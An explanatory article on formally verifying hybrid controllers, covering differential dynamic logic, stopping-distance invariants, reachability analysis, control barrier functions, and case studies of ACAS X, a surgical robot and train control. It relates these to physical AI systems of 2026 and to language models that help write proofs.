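# Lessons from verified hybrid controllers for guaranteeing the behavior of physical AI

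## What is a hybrid controller, and what does verifying one mean?

A hybrid controller is a computer program that controls a machine by making separate decisions, one after another, while the machine moves continuously. Aircraft autopilots, train protection systems and digital thermostats contain one. The name comes from the mathematical term "hybrid system", which *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) defines as a dynamical system with both discrete and continuous components. The paper's opening example is a car engine, in which a microprocessor (discrete) regulates the fuel injection (continuous).

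Verifying a hybrid controller means proving, as a mathematical theorem, that a stated accident cannot happen. Because the accident would happen in the physical world, the theorem has to cover the program and the physics together. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X among the cases for which engineers have proved such theorems.

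### Discrete decisions, continuous motion

Henzinger's thermostat is about the smallest complete example of a hybrid controller. The temperature x varies continuously, and the heater is either on or off. With the heater off, the temperature falls according to x′ = −0.1x, where x′ is the rate of change of x. With the heater on, x′ = 5 − 0.1x. The room starts at 20 degrees with the heater off. The heater may turn on once the temperature drops below 19 degrees, and must be on by the time the temperature reaches 18. As the room warms, the heater may turn off once the temperature rises above 21, and must be off by the time it reaches 22.

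In standard terms, the *plant* is the physical part that the controller acts on, as the equations describe it. In this room, that is the heater and the air. The *state* is the list of values that describes the system at one moment, here the temperature and whether the heater is on. The *controller* is the switching rule. A *safety property* is a condition that must hold at every moment, such as the temperature staying between 18 and 22 degrees.

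Neither equation keeps the room in range on its own. If the heater stays off, the temperature falls toward 0 degrees, and if it stays on, the temperature rises toward 50. The room stays in range only because the controller switches between the two, so an engineer cannot verify that it will by inspecting the program alone or the physics alone.

Henzinger's model assumes that the switch happens in time. A real digital thermostat works in *control cycles*, in which it reads the sensor, computes a command, sends it and waits for the next reading. The room keeps warming or cooling between readings. Suppose the program turns the heater off at the first reading above 21 degrees. The room needs about 0.35 units of time to warm from 21 to 22, so readings must never be further apart than that. If the unit is an hour, this is 21 minutes. The fall from 19 to 18 takes longer, about 0.54 units. A thermostat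 with a slower cycle can overheat the room even if its program has no bugs.

### A robot in a corridor

The same arithmetic applies to a robot that must not hit a wall. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, use such a robot as the running example for a set of tools that turns proved models into programs for real machines. The robot drives along a corridor toward an obstacle at distance d. Its top speed is V, and ε (epsilon) is the longest time that can pass between two decisions. Each cycle has two halves:

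- Controller: if d ≥ εV, the robot may drive at any speed v between 0 and V. Otherwise it has to stop, which means v = 0. Stopping is always an option. Either way, a timer restarts from zero.
- Plant: the distance shrinks at the rate v (in symbols d′ = −v) until the controller runs again, which happens after at most ε seconds.

The safety property is d ≥ 0, meaning that the robot never drives through the obstacle. The controller tests whether d ≥ εV because εV is the farthest the robot can travel before its next chance to stop. If at least that much room is left, d is still at least zero after a full cycle at top speed.

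If V = 0.5 m/s and ε = 0.2 s, the robot may drive only while it has at least εV = 0.1 m in front of it. If it starts 0.75 m from the wall at top speed and every cycle lasts the full 0.2 s, its distance from the wall at successive decisions is 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 m. At 0.05 m the test fails, and the robot stops.

Now suppose one cycle takes 0.4 s, perhaps because the computer was busy, so the robot covers 0.2 m before the next test. At the start of the run, this delay does no harm, because the distance drops from 0.75 to 0.55 m and the later tests still work. If the delay comes at 0.15 m, the model's distance ends at −0.05 m, which in a real corridor is a collision. The controller applied its rule correctly every time, but the assumption that no cycle lasts longer than 0.2 s was false. An engineer who expects delays of 0.4 s can set ε to that value and the proof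 still holds, but the robot must then stop whenever it has less than 0.2 m in front of it.

The equation d′ = −v also assumes that the obstacle stands still and that the robot reaches its new speed instantly. If a person walks toward the robot, d shrinks faster than the equation allows. Bohrer and colleagues ran their controller on a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s and cycles of 180 to 220 milliseconds, so εV is at most 5.5 cm. That robot rolls about 2.5 cm before it stops, and the team built this margin into the sensed distance to keep the simple model close to the robot's actual motion.

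The model deliberately leaves the choice of v open. A program that moves slowly and one that always goes at top speed are both safe if they obey the test. The theorem therefore covers a family of controllers, including ones nobody has written yet.

### The form of the guarantee

Every guarantee of this sort has the same shape: if the starting conditions hold, and the plant behaves as the model describes, then the safety property holds at all times. Platzer writes it as P → [α]Q in differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for stating and proving properties of programs that contain differential equations. Here P is the starting condition, α is the hybrid system, and the square brackets mean "after every run of". For the corridor robot, the formula is

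d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0 → [(ctrl; plant)\*] d ≥ 0

where ∧ means "and", and the star means that the pair of controller and plant repeats any number of times. "After every run" may sound weaker than "at all times", but in this logic a stretch of motion may end at any instant. Each instant is therefore the end of some run, and the property has to hold there too.

The formula's starting condition appears in front of the arrow. The assumptions about the plant, such as the stationary obstacle and the limit on cycle time, are also conditions, but they appear inside the brackets as part of the system's description. Bohrer and colleagues call assumptions about the environment just as safety-critical as the control logic.

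Starting conditions are easy to get wrong as well. Platzer's example is the claim that a ball starting at height H above the floor will bounce but never rise above H. This is false if someone has thrown the ball upward. To make the claim true, Platzer adds that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls downward, and that the ball leaves each bounce at the speed with which it landed, though a bounce that loses speed would also work. Attempting a proof exposes such omissions, because the proof fails until someone adds the missing condition.

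The guarantee also covers only the specified property. For example, a robot that never moves satisfies d ≥ 0. The claim that it can reach the end of the corridor is a different kind of property, called *liveness*, and dL has a separate notation for it, which means that Q is true after some run.

### How this differs from testing and statistics

A test runs the machine in some cases and records the outcome. Suppose the 0.4-second delay occurs once per run of the corridor robot, in a random driving cycle. In the run from 0.75 m, the delay causes a collision only if it falls in one particular cycle out of seven, so six runs in seven end safely, and a tester who tries three or four may never see a collision. The proof, by contrast, covers every starting distance and every permitted speed, but only for cycles of at most ε. No proof can establish how long cycles take on a given computer, so someone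 has to measure them.

Safety statistics extend testing to whole fleets, but they require a great deal of driving. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) put the American death rate at roughly one per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does at least as well, its developers would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars more than 12 years of driving around the clock. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

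The robotaxi operator Waymo has since covered nearly that distance, driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By the company's own figures, its cars had 0.01 crashes per million miles that caused serious injury or worse, against a human benchmark of 0.21. This is strong evidence, and in one respect it is better than a proof, because it includes crashes whose causes no engineer had thought to model. But the rate covers surface streets in five urban areas, and Waymo could compute it only after driving the miles. Unlike a proof, which rules out crashes as long as the world stays within the model's assumptions, a low rate does not rule out any particular crash.

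### Physical AI in 2026

*Physical AI* is the current name for AI systems whose outputs move machines. These systems differ considerably in how directly they control the motors.

Learned low-level controllers, the layer closest to the motors, are neural networks that turn readings such as joint positions into motor commands many times a second. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, added one to its Helix 02 system in 2026. It runs a thousand times a second and keeps the robot balanced.

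A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLA model from Google DeepMind that controls an entire humanoid robot, Apptronik's Apollo 2. When asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin.

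Language models that plan are the farthest from the motors. They break a request into steps and leave the movement to other software. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) shows Google's planning model directing Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, to fetch a snack. The model calls Spot's ready-made functions for navigation and arm movement. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes a demonstration with an older version of the model, which the engineers limited to moving between locations, taking pictures, and identifying, grasping and placing objects. The model could combine these actions in any order but could not add new ones, and Spot's existing software did the walking and grasping.

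One robot can combine several of these layers with very different cycle times. In Figure's design, a vision-language model runs 7 to 9 times a second, an action network 200 times and the balance layer 1,000 times. If the robot moves at 0.5 m/s and no cycle runs late, εV is about 7 cm for the slowest layer and 0.5 mm for the fastest.

All of these systems are hybrid controllers in Henzinger's sense, since they issue discrete commands to a machine in continuous motion. But they lack a short rule like d ≥ εV that a person can read and reason about. Their makers report scores instead. Hansen and Xu report that their model identifies important moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. They also report that the model halts a humanoid when a person comes near. These results are useful, but they don't establish how close the person may get, how fast the robot may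 be moving, or what happens when the model is wrong.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. Robots are also getting faster. According to Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter* (2026), humanoid robots beat human records in the 100, 400 and 1,500 meters and the high jump in August 2026, but they still struggle to enter factories.

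A conditional guarantee would help such a maker in at least two ways. First, it would provide evidence that does not rely on a long operating record. A new humanoid has no record comparable to Waymo's mileage, and its software changes quickly. Parada reports that engineers can adapt Google's on-device VLA model to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Statistics from the old body may be poor evidence about the new one. A theorem like the one for the corridor robot does not depend on which network picks the speed, so it still holds when the network changes, though a new body requires re-examining the plant.

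The other benefit is a clearer division of responsibility. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER*, the developer page for the planning model, warns that generative models can make mistakes and that robots can cause damage, and it gives the developer the vague duty of keeping the robot's surroundings safe. The corridor robot's developer would instead have three specific duties: to keep the speed at or below V, to keep every cycle within ε, and to let nothing move toward the robot.

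## How is a hybrid controller proved safe?

A controller that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and it may have infinitely many permitted commands at each one. Engineers can't check every possible run individually, so they use methods that cover all the runs at once. Theorem proving uses the rules of a logic to derive safety from the equations. Reachability analysis computes a region that contains every state the machine can reach. A control barrier function limits the controller's commands more tightly as the machine nears the edge of the safe region.

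### Taking a program apart

Theorem proving starts from a single program that contains both the controller and the physics. In dL, such a program has six building blocks:

- x := e sets x to the value e, which takes no time.
- ?Q tests whether Q is true and abandons the run if it is false.
- α; β runs α and then β.
- α ∪ β runs either α or β, and leaves open which.
- α\* repeats α any number of times, including zero.
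- x′ = f(x) & Q lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true.

For example, a := −b ∪ (?safe; a := A) describes a controller that either brakes at rate b or, if the condition *safe* holds, accelerates at rate A. The formula [α]P means that P holds after every run of α.

Abandoned runs do not count as runs. The corridor robot's formula uses this rule to limit cycle time by setting Q to t ≤ ε, where t is the time since the last decision. The rule can also make a proof worthless. If someone writes a test that no run can pass, there are no runs, so every property is true "after every run".

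A theorem prover breaks the program into smaller pieces. The formula [α ∪ β]P is true exactly when [α]P and [β]P are both true, so an engineer can prove the braking and accelerating cases separately. The prover removes an assignment by substitution, because P(x) is true after x := e exactly when P(e) is true before it. Only statements about real numbers remain, such as "if b > 0 and d > v²/(2b), then d > 0". A computer can decide any such statement, given enough time.

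### Reducing endless operation to one cycle

This leaves the star, since a loop may repeat any number of times. To deal with it, the engineer looks for an invariant J, a condition that survives every cycle, and proves three things:

- J is true at the start.
- If J is true before a cycle, it is true after every run of that one cycle.
- Wherever J is true, the safety property is true.

J then holds after one cycle, therefore after two, and so on without end.

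Platzer proves the claim about the bouncing ball with the invariant 2gx = 2gH − v², where x is the ball's height, H its starting height, v its velocity and g the acceleration of gravity. At the start, x = H and v = 0, so the equation is true. While the ball is in the air, the left side changes at the rate 2gx′ = 2gv and the right side at the rate −2vv′ = −2v(−g) = 2gv, so the two sides stay equal. A bounce without losses reverses v but doesn't change v², so the equation still holds. Since v² is never negative, x can never exceed H.

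The middle part of this argument is a *differential invariant*. It uses only the rates of change, so nobody has to solve the differential equation, which is useful because most equations of motion have no solution that can be written as a simple formula.

The safety property rarely works as the invariant. A robot 1 cm from a wall and moving toward it at 1.5 m/s has not collided, so it satisfies d > 0, but it will collide before the next cycle ends. The invariant must also exclude such states.

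### How much room a robot needs

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, prove the safety of controllers for wheeled robots that cannot stop instantly. In the simplest controller, the robot either brakes at rate b or, if it has enough room, accelerates at rate A. It decides again after at most ε seconds. Proving this controller safe requires working out how much room is enough.

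A robot driving straight at a wall at speed v, braking with constant deceleration b, takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b). The invariant is that the distance to the wall exceeds this braking distance. Braking preserves the invariant because both distances shrink at the same rate.

Accelerating uses up room and also lengthens the braking distance. In the worst case the robot accelerates for the full ε seconds:

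1. It covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v + Aε.
2. From that speed it needs (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop, which equals v²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv).
3. Together, it needs v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

If v = 1.5 m/s, b = 2 m/s², A = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the robot covers 0.155 m while it accelerates to 1.6 m/s, and then needs 0.64 m to stop. So it may accelerate only if it has more than 0.795 m in front of it.

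An earlier method for avoiding obstacles, the dynamic window algorithm of 1997, checked only the first term, v²/(2b), which is 0.5625 m here. Mitsch and colleagues point out that this neglects the robot's reaction time. Suppose a robot using this check is 0.57 m from the wall and accelerates. At its next decision, it has 0.415 m left but needs 0.64 m to stop. Even if it then brakes fully, it hits the wall at about 0.95 m/s.

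If the obstacle can move at up to V, the margin must also include the distance it can travel while the robot reacts and stops. The robot takes up to ε + (v + Aε)/b seconds to do this, during which the obstacle covers at most Vv/b + (A/b + 1)εV. With a time of 0.9 s, a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.26 m, which increases the margin to about 2.06 m.

A robot's designer can promise *passive safety*, which means that no collision happens while the robot is moving. In symbols, v ≠ 0 → d > 0, where v is the robot's speed and d is its distance to the nearest obstacle. No safety margin can rule out every collision with something that moves, because a person can walk into a parked robot.

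Passive safety has an obvious gap, since a robot that stops directly in front of a forklift satisfies it. *Passive friendly safety* closes the gap by also leaving the obstacle room to stop. If the obstacle reacts within τ seconds and brakes at b_o, this adds V²/(2b_o) + τV. It also takes a second proof, that the obstacle has at least one way of stopping in time. For an obstacle with τ = 0.5 s and b_o = 2 m/s², the margins compare as follows:

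| Property | What the robot must avoid | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | Hitting something that stands still | 0.80 m |
| Passive safety | Any collision while the robot is moving | 2.06 m |
| Passive friendly safety | The same, and stopping where the obstacle cannot stop in time | 3.25 m |

Larger margins require lower speeds. For a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.05 s, Mitsch and colleagues calculate a speed limit of 1.48 m/s when the nearest obstacle is 1.25 m away and stationary. If obstacles may move at 1 m/s, the limit is 0.77 m/s. With only 0.25 m of clearance, as in a doorway, the limit is 0.61 m/s for stationary obstacles and little more than 0.1 m/s for moving ones.

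The full theorems cover robots that drive in arcs, which makes the proofs somewhat more cautious. To keep the arithmetic manageable, the team measures distance along the two axes of the floor and requires the whole margin along at least one of them. If an obstacle lies diagonally ahead, the robot may need 1.12 m when 0.80 m would be enough.

The team proved the theorems with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL. They wrote a 12-line script of hints for passive safety, and the prover used it to build a proof of 51,956 steps in under five minutes, most of which went to arithmetic. A proof that a robot can always get across an intersection took 234 lines.

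### Reachability analysis

In reachability analysis, an engineer gives a tool a set of starting states, the equations and a set of forbidden states. The tool moves the whole starting set forward in short time steps and checks whether any part of it touches the forbidden set.

Suppose the ground robot starts between 2.0 and 2.1 m from the wall, moving toward it at between 1.4 and 1.5 m/s, and accelerates at 1 m/s². After 0.1 s it is between 1.845 and 1.955 m from the wall, and its speed is between 1.5 and 1.6 m/s. These two ranges form a box that contains every state the robot can be in, but also some states that cannot occur. For example, a robot that is still 1.955 m away must have started at 1.4 m/s, so it cannot be going at 1.6 m/s.

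An *over-approximation* is a set that contains all the reachable states and perhaps others. If it contains no forbidden states, the robot cannot reach one. If it does contain some, the engineer does not know whether the robot can reach any of them or whether they are all among the extra states.

The extra states accumulate because each step starts from the box that the last step produced. For example, the state of a gently swinging pendulum, given by its position and suitably scaled speed, circles a fixed point. If the initial states form a small upright square, then after an eighth of a turn the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright square around it has sides √2 times as long. After eight such steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed square has sides 16 times too long. This factor grows as the steps get shorter, approaching 535. Tools reduce the problem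 by using shapes that can turn with the motion, which takes more computation.

Error also grows with the state's dimension, which is the number of values it contains. The smallest square around a disk has 27% more area than the disk. In ten dimensions, the smallest box around a ball has about 400 times the ball's volume.

Discrete choices also multiply the work. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-lane highway on which each car has three possible intentions and four possible kinds of path, giving 12 combinations for one car and up to 36 million for seven. The tool, also called Verse, follows only the combinations that its analysis reaches. It verified one scenario with seven agents and 37 modes in 90 seconds on a laptop. In scenarios with many agents, it was about ten times faster than JuliaReach, an established tool. Its reachable sets were looser, which can cause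 false alarms but cannot hide a collision.

Unlike theorem proving, reachability analysis needs no invariant from the engineer, but the result usually covers a limited time. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* that numerical tools lose precision over long periods. Their example is a 2025 competition problem about predators and prey, in which the goal was to cover just 3.64 units of time. But if the computed set at some point fits back inside the starting set, the whole cycle repeats, so the result holds forever and the tool has found an invariant by itself.

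### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns an invariant into a limit on commands that a computer can apply while the machine runs. It is a function h of the state x, with h(x) ≥ 0 in the safe region. Wherever h(x) ≥ 0, the machine must have some available command u that satisfies

h′(x, u) ≥ −γh(x)

where h′(x, u) is the rate at which h changes under that command, and γ (gamma) is a positive number that the designer chooses. Some versions replace γh with another increasing function of h. Deep inside the safe region h is large, so the inequality lets it fall quickly. At the edge h is zero and may not fall at all. If the controller always obeys the inequality, h never becomes negative.

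For a robot facing a wall, h cannot simply be the distance d. The distance changes at the rate −v, which the robot cannot alter instantly by braking, so near the wall there may be no command that satisfies the inequality. *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), distinguishes states that are not yet failures from the smaller set of states in which the machine can still prevent one. A drone flying too fast toward an obstacle has not yet failed, but it can no longer avoid the crash.

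The invariant from the stopping-distance proof supplies a better choice, h = d − v²/(2b). If a is the robot's acceleration, h changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b), and the inequality becomes

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

for a moving robot. Full braking, a = −b, always satisfies this, because it keeps h constant.

To use the barrier as a safety filter, the computer takes the command u_des that the main controller wants and finds the closest one that obeys the limit:

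minimize ‖u − u_des‖² subject to h′(x, u) ≥ −γh(x), with u within the limits of the motors and brakes.

This is a *quadratic program* when the command enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does for many robots. Computers can solve a small quadratic program within each control cycle.

With the same numbers as before and γ = 10 per second, suppose the main controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² at a speed of 1.5 m/s. At 0.80 m from the wall, the limit is 1.17 m/s², so the filter leaves the command unchanged. At 0.60 m, the limit is −1.5 m/s², so the filter brakes at 1.5 m/s². The simplest controller that Mitsch and colleagues proved safe would brake at the full 2 m/s² here, although they also proved one that may choose values in between.

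At 0.79 m the filter wrongly lets the robot accelerate at 1 m/s², because the limit there is 1.03 m/s². One cycle later the robot is moving at 1.6 m/s with 0.635 m left, but it needs 0.64 m to stop. The inequality assumes that the filter can correct the command at every instant, but this filter acts only every 0.1 s. The designer has to choose a smaller γ or add a margin. The stopping-distance rule, which includes ε, would not have let the robot accelerate at 0.79 m.

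Hsu and colleagues observe that a safe region is usually easy to find but may be too small to be useful. They give the example of prototype driverless cars that failed to merge into moderate traffic and took the off-ramp instead. For the robot and the wall, h ≥ 0 marks the largest possible safe region, because from any state outside it the robot hits the wall even under full braking. Finding any useful h for a machine with dozens of joints can be a research project.

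### What a computer cannot decide

No algorithm can decide, for every hybrid system, whether it is safe. Hybrid programs can simulate any ordinary computer program, so such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

Some parts of the task are decidable, including arithmetic on real numbers, but the computation required in the worst case grows doubly exponentially with the number of times a statement alternates between "for all" and "there exists". This limits how detailed a model can be. Sine and cosine can make the arithmetic undecidable. Mitsch and colleagues avoided them by describing the robot's direction with two extra variables that have their own differential equations.

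It is also decidable whether a proposed arithmetic condition is an invariant of a given differential equation. A computer can therefore check a proposed invariant reliably, but it has no method that always finds one for the whole system. Platzer also shows that whenever a safety formula is true, dL can express the invariants its proof needs, though this does little to help an engineer find them.

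So people still supply the model, bounds such as b and ε, the safety property and, in harder cases, the invariant. For a barrier function they supply h, and for reachability analysis they supply the starting set and a suitable step size.

### Automation in 2025 and 2026

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition shows how much of this work software can take over. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026), KeYmaera X proved all eight of the larger case studies (three on trains, three on aircraft and two on robots) when people supplied scripts. Without help it proved five, the same number as in 2025. But on 141 smaller problems about continuous motion alone, the number it proved without help rose from 59 to 85.

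Reachability tools have a separate competition. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) on nonlinear dynamics covers six tools and seven problems, but only two of the problems include discrete switching. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how well the tools handle hybrid controllers than of how well they handle continuous motion.

Large language models can now help with theorem proving. Kabra and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X and gave it five case studies that the prover could not solve alone. GPT-5 writes a proof script, and KeYmaera X runs it. If the script fails, GPT-5 summarizes what went wrong and writes another. The combined system proved all five, within a budget of $24 each. When the team replaced the summaries with a full record of earlier attempts, the system proved only two.

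One of the five concerns a forest department that must keep predators and prey above minimum numbers. The department can add animals, but it does not know how long it will have to wait before it can add more. GPT-5's proof relies on the one pair of population sizes at which births and deaths balance. If the department raises both populations to those sizes, they stay there however long the wait is. This works only if neither population starts above its balance point, an assumption built into the model of the forest. GPT-5 had to find this strategy, a loop invariant to match it and a rarely used rule for differential equations. The final script has 49 lines.

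Another case study, about the coolant system of a nuclear power plant, had taken a human expert three days, while GPT-5 took about 47 minutes at a cost of $6.90.

If a language model makes a mistake here, the result is a failed proof, not a false theorem. KeYmaera X checks every logical step with a core of under 2,000 lines of code, although it normally accepts arithmetic results from an outside program without checking them. The prover does not protect against a wrong model of the robot, such as one that assumes a braking rate the tires cannot deliver.

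The team also had GPT-5 design the control rules from a model and an informal description of the strategy they wanted. It produced verified rules for four of the five systems, for $0.70 to $5.50 each, but used up its $10 budget on the fifth, the coolant system, without success. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so these results probably understate what AI can do now.

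## What has verification found in real aircraft, trains and robots?

The most detailed published case is ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots when another aircraft is about to come too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began the project to replace TCAS, the warning system that large passenger aircraft already carried, and funded a verification team that worked alongside the developers. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) reports what that team found in "run 13", the current version at the time.

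### ACAS X and its score table

ACAS X tells the pilot to change vertical speed but never to turn. It has 16 advisories for encounters with a single aircraft, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" and "do not climb", plus a message that the pilot need not act. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, which the developers define as two aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

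ACAS X's developers computed its rules for choosing an advisory instead of writing them by hand. They built a probabilistic model of how aircraft climb, descend and turn, and attached a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to an alert. From these, a computer calculated a table of scores for every advisory in every modeled situation. In flight, ACAS X looks up the table entries closest to the current situation, interpolates between them and picks the advisory with the best score.

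The table covers every combination of 187 relative horizontal speeds, 37 angles, 101 distances, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 45 height differences, and 33 states describing the previous advisory and whether the pilot is following it. This gives 648,591,384,375 points.

The team first proved, without reference to the table, in which situations each advisory is safe, and then checked whether the table's advice agreed. It took this approach because no invariant fits a table like this, where any entry may differ arbitrarily from its neighbors. Also, no table can prevent every near collision, because some encounters begin too late for any maneuver to help.

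### Safe regions

The *safe region* of an advisory is the set of situations in which following it prevents a near collision. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on in level flight at the same height, and ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. In the model, the pilot accelerates upward at no less than a quarter of gravity. If the pilot reacts at once, the aircraft reaches that climb rate within 3.1 seconds and is 100 feet higher within about 5.6 seconds. The advisory is safe if the other aircraft needs longer than that to come within 500 feet.

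A slow reaction changes the result considerably. The model lets the pilot maneuver freely during the delay, with an acceleration of up to a third of gravity. In the worst case, the pilot pushes the nose down for three seconds before starting to comply, and the aircraft needs about 17 seconds to get 100 feet above its original height.

Jeannin and colleagues expressed such regions as formulas that use only arithmetic on positions and speeds. They proved in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, that no near collision occurs in the model if every advisory satisfies its formula. The theorem covers the entire future of the encounter, so checking a table point takes one calculation and no simulated flights.

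### Fifteen billion counterexamples

The team checked every point in the table. Assuming a 3-second delay, it found 15,160,434,734 counterexamples (2.3% of the table), where the table's advisory failed the test but another available advisory would have passed.

The other 97.7% also includes points at which no advisory passes the check, so not all of them were safe. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) count these points separately in a longer account, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, for the roughly 196 billion points with no earlier advisory in force. They found 10.4 to 13.5 billion, depending on the assumptions about the pilot, which is nearly as many as the counterexamples.

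Neither percentage is an accident rate. Many of the combinations may rarely occur in flight, and the developers spaced the points more closely where danger is greater, for example every 50 feet when the aircraft are at similar heights.

One counterexample shows how an advisory can cause the accident it should prevent. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead of the pilot's aircraft and 1,200 feet above it, and the horizontal gap closes at 180 feet per second. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the intruder is descending at the same rate. If both continue, they reach the same height after 12 seconds, still 1,840 feet apart horizontally. When the horizontal gap reaches zero about 10 seconds later, the pilot's aircraft is some 1,000 feet above the intruder.

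But the table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who immediately obeys levels off within about 6 seconds, after gaining another 155 feet. The intruder keeps descending, and after 21 seconds the two aircraft are at the same height and only 240 feet apart.

The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and the developers began improving the system's timing estimates. Jeannin and colleagues presented this as a benefit of verification, but a year later they added that the developers had independently found the same kind of behavior through simulation. This error alone therefore does not show that a proof was necessary.

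### Why a counterexample was not always a danger

The first model assumed that the pilot follows an advisory forever, but ACAS X can issue a new one every second. It often starts with a mild advisory to avoid disturbing the pilot more than necessary. When the team ran many of the counterexamples through the full system, later advisories resolved many of the encounters.

The team therefore proved a second set of regions, in which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still correct it. This reduced the number of counterexamples from billions to millions:

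| Pilot's delay | Largest acceleration during the delay | Counterexamples, no correction allowed | Counterexamples, later correction allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Almost none | 15.38 billion | 266 million |
| 1 s | 1/6 of gravity | 15.03 billion | 117 million |
| 3 s | 1/3 of gravity | 14.95 billion | 278 million |
| 5 s | 1/2 of gravity | 15.33 billion | 899 million |

Some of the remaining millions are probably false alarms too. The team proved that its conditions are sufficient for safety, but not that they are necessary. The analysis also fixes the correction in advance, whereas ACAS X chooses it later, based on what the pilot did. A pilot who accelerates at 0.5 g in the wrong direction may also be unrealistic.

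Others look like real errors. In one, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 feet higher, 1,500 feet away and descending faster, at 3,000 feet per minute. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. ACAS X can later order a faster descent, but only up to 2,500 feet per minute, so the pilot can't get out of the way in time by descending. An order to climb at the start would have worked.

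### What the ACAS X proofs leave out

In the model, both aircraft fly straight and the intruder never changes its vertical speed. ACAS X has exact data on every position and speed. There is only one intruder, and it has no collision avoidance system. The comparison covers only the score table, not the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground or for coordination with another equipped aircraft. Later proofs let the intruder maneuver, and other researchers have replaced the table with neural networks.

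The team also did not check cases between the table points where interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best one at any of the surrounding points. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. Platzer lists ACAS X among the applications of his logic, but the theorem is about the safe regions, and the team did not prove that ACAS X stays inside them.

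The developers also received sets of counterexamples to use as stress tests. The team suggested building the safe regions into ACAS X itself, either as a penalty when the computer calculates the table, as a final check that replaces an unsafe advisory, or as one more adjustment in flight. These suggestions were still under discussion in 2015.

### A surgical robot that could push its tool out of bounds

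*Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) examined the software of an experimental robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the same instrument. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out the permitted volume with flat virtual boundaries. The tool moves freely in the middle of this volume. The robot resists more as the tool nears a boundary and stops it at the boundary. The safety property is that a tool that starts inside the volume never leaves it.

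An earlier version of the algorithm slowed all motion near a boundary, even motion away from it. It kept the tool inside the boundaries in experiments, including a procedure on a cadaver, but made it needlessly hard to back away from one. The developers then wrote a rule that removes only the part of the motion toward the boundary. They knew that the calculation behaved irregularly where boundaries meet at an acute angle, but they didn't know whether this mattered in practice.

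Removing motion toward a boundary has the same effect as adding a push away from it. Where two boundaries form a narrow wedge, a push away from one is partly a push toward the other, so the correction for the second boundary can drive the tool through the first. The team found this when one case of an attempted proof failed and produced a counterexample.

A second flaw came from timing. The team had first proved safety for a single boundary, using a model in which the robot reacts instantly. That proof was correct, but it did not apply to the real robot, which could take up to 18.2 milliseconds to react. A tool moving at 60 mm per second covers 1.1 mm in that time, so it could cross a thin zone of resistance before the robot responded.

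The redesigned algorithm predicts the tool's path over the next cycle. If the path would cross a boundary, the algorithm multiplies the tool's whole velocity by a number between 0 and 1. This slows the tool without turning it, so a correction for one boundary can't undo the correction for another. The final proof covers any number of flat boundaries at any angle, though it simplifies the relation between the surgeon's force and the tool's speed. The team published a proof of the new algorithm but no trial of it on the robot.

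*Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013), a tutorial for engineers, proves a simplified variant safe for one boundary. This is a reasonable teaching example, but the wedge problem requires at least two boundaries.

### Trains

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a standard for keeping trains apart. In its most advanced form, level 3, a radio center gives each train permission to travel up to a certain point and extends it as the track ahead clears. If permissions never overlap and every train stays within its own, no two trains can collide. An engineer can therefore prove a whole railway safe by reasoning about one train and the radio center.

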